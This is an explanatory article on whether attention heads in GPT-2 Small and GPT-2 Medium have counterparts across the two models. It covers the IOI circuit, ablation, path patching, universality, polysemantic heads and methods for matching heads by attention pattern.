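# Do attention heads in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium play the same roles?

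## GPT-2's sizes, attention heads and circuits

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The four models share the same transformer design but differ in size. A transformer relies heavily on attention heads, small units that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and the largest has 1,200.

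Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations a trained network performs, and they have described many of GPT-2 Small's heads individually. They often say that one of these heads has a counterpart in a larger GPT-2 model, meaning a head at a different depth that does the same job. Whether this is true of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium depends on what a head computes and how researchers determine its job.

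### Four sizes of one design

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Width of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 20 | 720 | 1,280 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

The layer counts and widths come from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2. *MARS-M* (2025), a paper on training methods, also lists the number of heads per layer. In every row, the width divided by the number of heads per layer is 64, which is the number of dimensions each head works in. Larger GPT-2 models therefore have more layers and more heads per layer, but each head is the same size.

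OpenAI trained all four models on the same corpus, WebText, which holds about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models also share a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so any given sentence breaks into the same tokens in Small as in Medium, which makes the two easier to compare. But OpenAI trained each size separately, so their weights differ, and head 5 in layer 5 of Small has no special connection to the head with the same number in Medium.

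### The residual stream

At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token) plus a learned vector for the position. Each layer then reads the stream and adds to it, first the outputs of its attention heads and then the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP. After the last layer the vector at position $i$ is a plain sum:

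$$x_i^{\text{final}} = x_i^{\text{start}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_i + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m_i$$

To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. An MLP works on one position at a time, so only the attention heads can carry information from one position to another.

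Elhage and colleagues note that the stream has no privileged basis. If one rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. So the 300th coordinate of the stream in Small has no fixed meaning of its own, let alone one it shares with the 300th coordinate in Medium. Comparing the raw outputs of two heads from different models number by number therefore would not work.

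Analysts usually leave biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling that GPT-2 applies before each read) out of such formulas. This seems a fairly mild simplification. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and Schaeffer (2025) used fine-tuning to remove the rescaling from every GPT-2 size, and GPT-2 XL's loss rose by only 0.03. But the fine-tuning also changed the weights, so the result is weaker evidence about the original models' heads.

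### One head, step by step

For a single attention head at the last token of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", let $x_i$ be the residual stream at that token just before the head's layer, and $x_j$ the stream at some position $j \le i$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the head's computation in slightly different notation.

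1. The head forms a query from the vector at "to" and a key from the vector at each position up to that point. Both are lists of 64 numbers.

$$q_i = W_Q\, x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K\, x_j$$

2. It compares the query with every key by a dot product, divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, and applies a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / 8)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / 8)}$$

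3. It forms a value from the vector at each position and averages the values, using the weights from step 2.

$$v_j = W_V\, x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

4. It multiplies the average by an output matrix, which brings the 64 numbers back to the full width of the stream, and adds the result to the stream at "to".

$$h_i = W_O\, r_i$$

The head does this at every position, and the weights $A_{ij}$ for the whole sentence make up its attention pattern, a table with one row per token. If the row for "to" has 0.6 under "Mary", the value from "Mary" gets 60% of the weight in the head's average at that position.

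Substituting the steps into each other shows that the four matrices only ever act in pairs:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,x_j, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call the first pair, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. They call the second, $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. A head's attention pattern therefore describes only half of what it does. In GPT-2 Small, some heads that attend from "to" to "Mary" raise the score of "Mary", while others with the same pattern lower it.

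One can also multiply the OV circuit by the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get $W_U W_O W_V W_E$. This table has about 2.5 billion entries, each giving how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. Because Small and Medium share a vocabulary, their tables have the same rows and columns, unlike their raw matrices. The table is exact only for a head that reads bare embeddings. It is inexact for a head in layer 9, for example, because nine layers have already added to the stream that the head reads.

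Those additions let an early head change a later head's queries, keys or values. The standard example is the induction head. Suppose the text contains "John went" and an early head attends from each token to the one before it. At "went", it writes to the stream that the previous token was "John". When "John" appears again, a later head can form a query that matches this information, so it attends to "went" and raises the score of "went" as the next token. The early head is a previous-token head and the later one is an induction head. Together they continue any sequence that has already occurred in the text.

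### A circuit for one task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses "circuit" to mean a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that is responsible for some behaviour. (The terms "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" use the word in an older sense, for parts of a single head.) Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit responsible for one narrow skill of GPT-2 Small, indirect object identification (IOI). Their example is the sentence about Mary and John, which names two people, repeats one of them, and stops where the other name should come, so the right next token is "Mary".

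They generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \ln \frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}$$

The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains that taking a difference cancels the effect of components that raise both names equally. The difference can also be split into contributions from each component, because the final stream is a sum. Leaving aside the final layer normalisation, a head that writes $h$ at the last position directly contributes $h \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$, where $u$ is a name's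 vector in the unembedding matrix.

A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out the one that occurs twice and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in GPT-2 Small that together do something close to this, and sorted them into seven roles. The paper's longer names for four of the roles are in brackets.

- Previous-token heads attend from each token to the one before it, and so mark "went" as the token that followed "John".
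- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write that the name has occurred before, and where.
- Induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went" and supply much the same information by another route.
- Inhibition heads (S-inhibition heads, S for subject) attend from "to" to the second "John" and steer the mover heads away from that name.
- Mover heads (name mover heads) attend from "to" to "Mary" and raise the score of "Mary".
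- Negative heads (negative name mover heads) attend to the same name as the mover heads and lower its score.
- Backup heads (backup name mover heads) take over the work of the mover heads when a researcher removes those.

Researchers label a head by its layer and then its number within the layer, counting both from 0. Head 9.9, one of the mover heads in Small, is therefore in the tenth layer. Some researchers write it as L9H9.

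The induction heads in this list play an unusual role. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by what it does on random tokens repeated in the same order: it attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's score. Two of the heads in the IOI circuit fit this definition well. But "went" would be a useless prediction after "gave a drink to", and in the circuit the induction heads' output serves as a pointer to the first "John". So one head can have two correct descriptions, each for its own kind of input. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) makes the dataset part of the definition of a behaviour, because an explanation that works on one set of inputs often fails on another. The same caution applies to roles, since "mover head" is shorthand for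 what a head reads, what it writes and how its output affects the rest of the model on sentences of a stated kind.

### Removing a head

Attention patterns and weights suggest what a head might be doing. To learn whether the model depends on that head, researchers intervene. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which they remove the head's contribution and see what changes.

A crude way to knock out a head is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a sort of constant. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". These sentences keep the grammar of the original, but no name occurs twice and neither of the first two names is the obvious answer. An average over ordinary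 IOI sentences would have kept the information that some name occurs twice, which several of the heads detect.

For one head and the sentence about Mary and John, mean ablation goes like this:

1. Run the model on many three-name sentences from the same template, and average the head's output at each position.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, putting the average in place of the head's own output. Every later component recomputes from the altered stream.
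3. Compare the logit difference with its value in an ordinary run.

A common variant skips the averaging and replaces the head's output with its output on a single three-name sentence. The choice of replacement sentences affects how important a head appears. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that head 5.5, an induction head, ranks second in importance with the three-name sentences, but that a simpler swap of names would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26.

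Ablation can also test a whole circuit, by removing everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads outside their circuit, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. It did worse on a harsher test, in which they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the gap in logit difference between the two reached as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original 3.56. The list of 26 heads is therefore good but incomplete. Even so, the task has become a common test for new methods, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls it the most replicated in the field.

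What a replacement shows depends on its direction. Replacing a head's output in a run on the original sentence with its output from a three-name sentence shows whether the model needs the head. Restoring the original output in a run on the three-name sentence shows whether that output is enough to bring the behaviour back. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the two directions are not symmetric.

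### Patching a single route

When ablating a head lowers the logit difference, the head may, for example, have written "Mary" directly into the residual stream or influenced where a later head attends. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to distinguish between such effects. It changes what one head (the sender) passes to chosen later components (the receivers) and leaves the sender's other routes unchanged.

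The method uses four forward passes (runs of the model from input to output) to test, for example, whether an inhibition head acts on the queries of the mover heads.

1. Run the model on the three-name sentence and save what every head writes.
2. Run it on the original sentence and save the same.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, giving the inhibition head its output from pass 1 and holding every other head at its output from pass 2. The MLPs recompute. Save the queries that the mover heads would form from this stream.
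4. Run it on the original sentence a last time, changing only the mover heads' queries to the ones saved in pass 3. Everything after them recomputes as usual. Read off the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in pass 3 prevents the inhibition head from affecting the mover heads through a third head, so any change in pass 4 must come from the inhibition head's effect on the mover heads' queries. Wang and colleagues averaged the change over more than 200 pairs of sentences and found four heads with notably large effects. Patching all four at once made the mover heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", which is why the four are called inhibition heads.

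When the receiver is the end of the residual stream, the same passes measure a head's direct effect on the logits. Five heads in the last three layers stood out by this measure. Patching three of them, the mover heads, lowered the logit difference, while patching the other two, the negative heads, raised it. Wang and colleagues then worked backwards, looking at each stage for earlier heads that fed the ones they had already found. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended the method to any set of paths through a model.

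The description of head 9.9 is based on what it attends to, what it writes and what removing it does, all measured only in GPT-2 Small. Small has 144 heads in 12 layers and Medium has 384 in 24, so there are 55,296 ways to pair a head from Small with one from Medium, most of them at different depths. Comparing roles across the models requires a way to tell whether the two heads in a pair do the same job.

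## What it means for heads at different depths to play the same role

Researchers who say GPT-2 Medium works "the same way" as GPT-2 Small may be making any of three claims, listed from weakest to strongest.

- The models use the same algorithm. On the IOI task, for example, both find the repeated name, rule it out and copy the other one.
- The models contain the same types of head. Both have inhibition heads that do the ruling out, for example, and mover heads that do the copying.
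- Particular heads match. Head 9.9 in Small, for example, has one specific head in Medium as its counterpart.

Evidence for a shared algorithm, or for shared types of head, does not settle which heads match. There may not even be an answer.

### Shared algorithms without matching heads

Suppose two hypothetical models both solve the IOI task by the steps above. Model A has a single mover head, M, which raises the logit of the right name by 3. Model B has three mover heads, P, Q and R, which raise it by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The models share an algorithm and the same types of head, but no single head in Model B corresponds to M. P comes closest, but it raises the logit by less than half as much. The three heads might also divide the work by input, so that P acts when the right name comes first in the sentence and Q when it comes second. M would then match different heads on different sentences.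 We could still say that M does the same work as P, Q and R together, but that would be a claim about a group of heads rather than a match between individual heads.

A program that searched Model B's heads for the best match to M would still return P. Some head always scores highest, so the best match is weak evidence of a shared role unless it is close and clearly better than the runner-up.

The heads in Small and Medium cannot all be paired one to one, because Medium has 240 more. Models can also differ in how many heads do the same job. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that 3 to 6 heads carry out induction in Andrej Karpathy's version of GPT-2 at Small's size, depending on the threshold for counting a head. It reports 11 induction heads in Pythia 410M, an open model from the research group EleutherAI that has 384 heads, as GPT-2 Medium does. Even if each of the 3 to 6 heads had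 a counterpart among the 11, at least five of the 11 would be without one.

Interpretability researchers discuss these questions under the name of universality. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish a strong form, in which all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which models share underlying principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. They trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, as when adding hours on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. The networks consistently learned the same algorithm, which turns the two inputs into matrices, multiplies them and reads the answer off the product. Their exact circuits differed, because several sets of matrices work for this, and which sets a network learned, how many and in what order varied between training runs.

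These were tiny networks on a toy task. For larger models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also finds more support for weak universality than for strong. According to the review, the evidence for the strong form usually comes from measuring how similar models' internal representations are, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tested whether models use the same algorithm without describing the algorithm or matching any heads. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads that play no part in the IOI task, assuming that each variant still runs the original's algorithm. They then measured how often a model's internal activations were closer to those of its own variants than to those of another model. The score is 1, and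 the two models count as using the same algorithm, if a model's own variants are closer only half of the time; it is 0 if they are always closer. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families.

This is fairly good evidence that Small and Medium use the same algorithm on IOI sentences, but it cannot show which heads match. Whether two models use the same algorithm also depends on how finely one describes it. Sun and Toneva prove that any two models with the same outputs count as equivalent if one leaves the level of detail open. For instance, "Give the name that occurs only once" describes every model that solves the task.

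A more specific claim is that different models form the same types of head. Olsson and colleagues noted in 2022 that work on attention heads tends to assume this, usually treating heads as the same type if they have the same attention patterns. The assumption can fail. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared language models with about a billion active parameters on IOI and other tasks. On IOI, the models differed both in which heads mattered and in which type of attention pattern carried the causal signal.

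### Head numbers, layer numbers and relative depth

A transformer adds up the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so their order makes no difference. Swapping all four matrices of head 5.1 with those of head 5.5 would not change GPT-2 Small's behavior on any text. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that there is therefore no reason to expect a head to do the same job as the head with the same number in another model, even if the two models have the same architecture and training data.

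The order of the layers matters because a head can read only what earlier layers have written. For example, induction would fail if the induction head were in an earlier layer than its previous-token head.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much later layers depend on earlier ones. Let $g_i(h)$ be everything that layer $i$ adds to a residual stream $h$, and let $j$ be the next layer. The effect of layer $i$ on what layer $j$ computes is

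$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

If $\delta_{ij}$ is zero, layer $j$ writes the same thing whether or not layer $i$ has acted. Kim and Lim divided the size of $\delta_{ij}$ by the size of what layer $j$ writes when layer $i$ is present. In Pythia 410M, which has the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-2 Medium, the average ratio rose from 0.35 before training to 0.62 at the last checkpoint they used. It also rose in the other six models they tested.

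This dependence may be weaker near the end of a model. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that skipping a layer in the second half of the pretrained models it examined changed the output but had little effect on what later layers computed. The order of layers therefore probably constrains early and middle heads more than late ones.

Since Medium has twice as many layers as Small, comparing raw layer numbers would be misleading. Researchers often use relative depth instead:

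$$\text{relative depth} = \frac{\text{layer number}}{\text{number of the last layer}}$$

Relative depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. Head 5.5, an induction head in Small, has a relative depth of 5/11, or about 0.45. In Medium, whose last layer is layer 23, the same relative depth corresponds to about 10.5, between layers 10 and 11. Those two layers contain 32 heads, so relative depth can narrow the search for a counterpart but cannot identify one.

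Some evidence suggests that layers at the same relative depth do similar work. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* compared two Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, it fitted a linear map that predicts the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The maps generally worked best between layers at the same relative depth, as if the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found a similar pattern across model sizes. In the second half of the network, predictions depended much less on earlier layers, and the drop came at about the same relative depth in each model.

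Both results concern whole layers, and two layers could hold similar information even if their models divided the work among heads quite differently. Some roles might also appear near the same layer number, rather than the same relative depth, in models of different sizes. For example, a duplicate-token head needs nothing from earlier layers, so it could be in the first layer of a model of any size.

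### Trott's five axes of correspondence

Depth is only one way two heads can be alike. Neuroscientists have a similar problem because no two brains are identical, so they compare cells by features such as their connections, gene expression and activity over time. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for comparing the parts of language models.

- Functional: the heads meet the same definition of a job. Removing either one might, for example, change its own model's predictions in the same way.
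- Developmental: the heads form at similar points in training, such as after the model has read 2 billion tokens.
- Positional: the heads sit at a similar depth, either absolute or relative.
- Relational: the heads interact with other components in similar ways. Two induction heads might both read what a previous-token head wrote.
- Configurational: the heads correspond to similar regions or geometric structures in the space of weights or activations.

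Induction heads are similar across models on most axes of this scheme. Trott notes that they meet the same functional definition in models of various sizes, form at similar times, work together with previous-token heads and tend to sit at similar relative depths. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plain-language account of the paper, Trott knew of no work that had tested induction heads on the remaining axis, the configurational one.

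OpenAI released only the finished GPT-2 models, so nobody can check when a head in the original Small or Medium formed. Configurational comparisons are possible but need care. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared small transformers trained from different random initializations and found that their features matched only after a rotation of the residual stream. Medium's residual stream is wider than Small's, so a rotation alone could not align the two.

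Trott largely accepts the objection that if two heads do the same job, it hardly matters when they formed or where they sit. Function is probably the only axis that two circuits must share to count as doing the same thing, since different systems often reach the same result in different ways, as they do in evolution. But Trott argues that the other axes are still informative. A difference in when two heads with the same job form is useful to know about, especially if another difference between the models explains the delay. Agreement on several axes also makes it more plausible that two circuits are the same.

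The reply seems right, but how much the extra axes add depends on how one defines function. If "previous-token head" means only a head that attends to the token before, its connections to other heads add information. But the roles in the IOI circuit already include these connections, since an inhibition head is defined as one that changes where the mover heads attend. The extra axes also may not determine which heads match. If P, Q and R in the invented Model B sat in the same layer, formed at the same time and fed the same later heads, M would still have no single counterpart.

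### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tried the scheme on previous-token heads, which are simple and useful enough that one would expect almost any language model to have them. The study covered Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds for each size. A seed sets the random choices in training, including the starting weights. Trott examined each of the 36 models at 16 points in training.

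The models read ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For every sentence, each head received a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{2,1} + A_{3,2} + \cdots + A_{n,n-1}}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $A_{2,1}$, for example, is the weight the head gives to the first token when processing the second. The score is the average weight the head gives to the preceding token. If those weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in a five-token sentence, the score is 0.7.

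Trott then followed the highest score of any head in each model. In all four sizes, this score began to rise steeply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate fairly well, so the shared timing of the rise is probably more informative.

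The heads' positions agreed much less. In the 14M model, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, a difference of a fifth of the model's depth. Positions also agreed fairly little between models of different sizes, although there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers. When Trott scored the heads another way, the findings about timing held up but those about position did not.

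This is a reason not to rely too heavily on relative depth when comparing Small with Medium. If even a very simple type of head can move by a layer when only the seed changes, then a similar depth or a modest difference in depth is weak evidence about whether two heads match. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) studies more generally how stable heads are across refits (models with the same architecture, trained again from a different random start).

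Trott's scores also measure only where heads attend. Trott did not examine what the heads write or the effect of removing them, and says that attention behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for establishing a head's function. Because each curve follows whichever head scores highest, the agreement on timing shows that the models develop the same type of head at about the same time, but it does not match individual heads between models.

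### Heads with several unrelated roles

So far a head's role has meant one job, but many heads seem to be polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated jobs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic.

They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. A feature might correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the text being a question. Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer of Small, on the attention-weighted averages from all twelve heads placed end to end. Each feature is therefore a list of 768 numbers, of which each head supplies 64. If $d_{i,k}$ is the part of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, the head's share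 of the feature is

$$s_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each of the 144 heads, the ten features in which the head had the largest share were inspected by eye to judge whether they were related. All ten were related for only 14 heads. Another 8 heads had one or two exceptions, 4 had features of exactly two kinds, and the remaining 118 were more mixed.

Kissane and colleagues checked one case without the autoencoders. Head 10.2 had features for copying digits, as in a caption that reads "Image 2/8" and later "Image 5/8", and for completing the random-looking ends of web links. They built a set of texts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating 10.2 did the most damage on both sets.

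The 90% figure is rough, however. Ten features is a small sample, so a head that seems to have one job may have others, which would make the true figure higher. On the other hand, the count depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of head 5.10 tracked the context of a passage, but the annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated. Someone else might reasonably call it a general context head. The method also leaves out features that depend on several heads at once.

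Even heads of the same type can differ. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in Small are both induction heads, but Kissane and colleagues found that 5.1 mostly acts when at least two tokens in a row have occurred before, while one is usually enough for 5.5. When they replaced the earlier token of a longer repeated stretch so that only one token still matched, head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would pick fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. If we know only that a head in Medium is an induction head, we can't tell which of the two it resembles.

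Anthropic researchers have found both kinds of case in a newer model, Claude Haiku 3.5. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for viewing what a head does across a wide range of text, and re-examines an early head that earlier work had described as measuring line width. The head does attend from one line break to the previous one, but it also links the two tokens that make up a year (1776 is split into "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words. Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that they are different jobs. One head can do all three because it can write different kinds of information in different directions of the residual stream, and later components can read them separately.

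A second head in the same model had seemed to specialise in answering multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It seemed instead to pick out whatever content the model was about to repeat, including in dialogue and sentiment classification. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has a single, general job, although they are not fully convinced. A narrow task can therefore hide a head's unrelated jobs or make one broad job look specialised.

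The IOI task is narrow in this sense, and a head's behaviour can vary even within it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared sentences where the right name comes first with sentences where it comes second. Head 9.9 is a mover head in both, but the signals that determine its attention differ.

Anyone who claims that two heads match therefore needs to specify the job and the kind of text. Head 10.2 in Small copies digits and completes web links, for example, and one head in Medium could do the first job while another, several layers away, does the second.

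## Comparing attention patterns on the same input

The simplest way to look for counterparts is to run GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium on the same text and compare where their heads attend. The models share a tokenizer, so a sentence of 15 tokens gives every head in both models an attention table with 15 rows and 15 columns. In every table, the entry in row 15, column 3 is the weight the head gives to the third token when processing the fifteenth. The heads' outputs can't be compared entry by entry in this way because the two models' residual streams differ in width.

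Any comparison has to search for matching heads, because pairing them by number would not help. *LEMON* (2026), which presents a method for detecting misbehavior from attention, compares two models that each have 32 layers of 32 heads. For a single hallucinated token, the attention values of same-numbered heads had a correlation of only 0.04. To find matches, researchers either score each head for a known behavior or compare its whole attention pattern with those of all the candidates.

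### Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

The scoring method uses an artificial input on which certain types of head are easy to recognise: a block of random tokens, repeated. With a block of five tokens, written here as letters, the input is

A B C D E A B C D E

At the second C, a previous-token head attends to the B one position back. A duplicate-token head attends to the first C, five positions back. An induction head attends to the first D, the token that followed C last time, four positions back. For a block of $n$ tokens, the three offsets are $1$, $n$ and $n-1$.

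To score a head for one of these behaviors:

1. Draw $n$ random tokens and write them out twice.
2. Run the model and save the head's attention pattern.
3. Average the weights at the chosen offset $d$ over the second copy. With positions counted from 0, this is

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n}^{2n-1} A_{i,\,i-d}$$

4. Repeat with fresh random tokens and average the scores.

A head that always puts all its attention at the offset scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over every token it can attend to scores about 0.03 with a block of 25 tokens.

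In ordinary text, a head might attend to an earlier word simply because that word would fit well next. Olsson and colleagues point out that a head cannot find the right token this way in a random sequence, so a high score indicates that it is using the repetition.

Studies construct the repeated input differently. Olsson and colleagues used blocks of 25 tokens, left out the most and least common tokens, and wrote each block four times. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used blocks of 50, also written four times. When a block appears more than twice, an induction head can attend to any of several earlier copies. Saanum (2025) tested four induction heads on a phrase written seven times in a row and found that one attended mostly to the latest copy, one to all the copies and one to the first, while the fourth attended to the surrounding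 tokens. Two heads can therefore have similar average scores but attend to different tokens.

In *Induction Mosaic*, Nanda maps the induction score of every head in about 40 open models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, reported looking for heads in GPT-2 that attend in this way and also raise the model's score for the attended token. Most of the candidates were in the middle layers or later. One example was head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL, at a relative depth of about 0.45, almost the same as head 5.5 in Small. That is only one hand-picked head, though, and Olsson and colleagues found that most of the induction heads in their 24-layer and 40-layer models came before the halfway point.

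These scores can show that two models both contain induction heads, but not which head in one model corresponds to which in the other, for example if Small has two high-scoring heads and Medium has six. Even the number of induction heads depends on the score threshold. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports that in Llama-3-8B, a newer open model from Meta, about 3% of heads score at least 0.3 and a few reach 0.98.

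The method also works only for behaviors with a fixed offset. A mover head attends to a name, which could be anywhere in the sentence, so testing the head on random tokens reveals little about its role.

### Comparing whole patterns

The other method compares heads directly on ordinary text using cosine similarity, so it needs no list of known types. Bali, Stanley and colleagues use it in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* to compare refits of the same architecture. They take one refit, $m$, as the anchor and look for a counterpart to each of its heads in another refit, $n$. Let $A_h^m(p)$ be the attention pattern of head $h$ in refit $m$ on prompt $p$, flattened into a vector.

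1. For each prompt, compute the cosine similarity between head $h$ and a candidate head $k$ in the other refit:

$$s_{hk}^{(m,n)}(p) = \frac{A_h^m(p)\cdot A_k^n(p)}{\lVert A_h^m(p)\rVert\;\lVert A_k^n(p)\rVert}$$

2. Average over the set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\bar{s}_{hk}^{(m,n)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} s_{hk}^{(m,n)}(p)$$

3. Keep the score of the best candidate:

$$s_h^{(m,n)} = \max_k\; \bar{s}_{hk}^{(m,n)}$$

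4. Average the best scores over all the other refits, where $N$ is the total number of refits:

$$S_h^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m} s_h^{(m,n)}$$

Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine runs from 0, when the heads never attend to the same place, to 1, when their patterns are identical. Bali and colleagues call the final average the head's stability. In their main analysis, the candidates come only from the same layer as the anchor head, but a variant includes every layer. To find head 9.9's counterpart in Medium, one would use the variant, with all 384 heads as candidates, and stop after step 3.

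*IAM* (Zhao, Li and Zhao, 2025) compared models of different sizes this way, in order to speed up a large model by giving it attention patterns from a small one. The best matches between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B, two sizes of the same Alibaba model, had an average cosine of 0.954. The average was only 0.568 between Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2-72B, which have different tokenizers and needed an extra step to align their tokens. This suggests that different sizes within a family have very similar attention patterns, but a cosine of 0.954 can be weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

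### What refits of the same model show

Bali and colleagues trained 26 architectures. Twenty-four were small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, each trained with one of two optimizers (the procedures that update the weights during training). The other two had GPT-2 Small's architecture, one for each optimizer. The researchers trained each small architecture 50 times and each GPT-2 Small version 5 times, and compared the heads on 100 varied prompts that ChatGPT wrote.

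Their study compares refits of one architecture at a time, not Small with Medium, and none of its models is as large as Medium. It is still relevant because, if a head is hard to find again in a refit of the same model, we should not expect to find it easily in a model with twice as many layers.

The middle layers were the least stable. In the model with 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and MLPs, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again near the end. In the 8-layer and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, so it may be larger still in Medium, which has 24 layers.

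Middle-layer heads were also the least similar to other heads in their own layer, while heads within an early or late layer were more alike. If all the heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, each will closely match several heads in any refit about equally well. High stability in the first layer may therefore show only that its heads share a pattern, and doesn't establish that individual heads have counterparts.

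When Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers, the scores rose slightly, which they expected because each head had more candidates. Most heads still matched best with a head in the same layer, but many middle-layer heads matched best with one in a neighboring layer. This fits Trott's finding that previous-token heads can shift by a layer between seeds.

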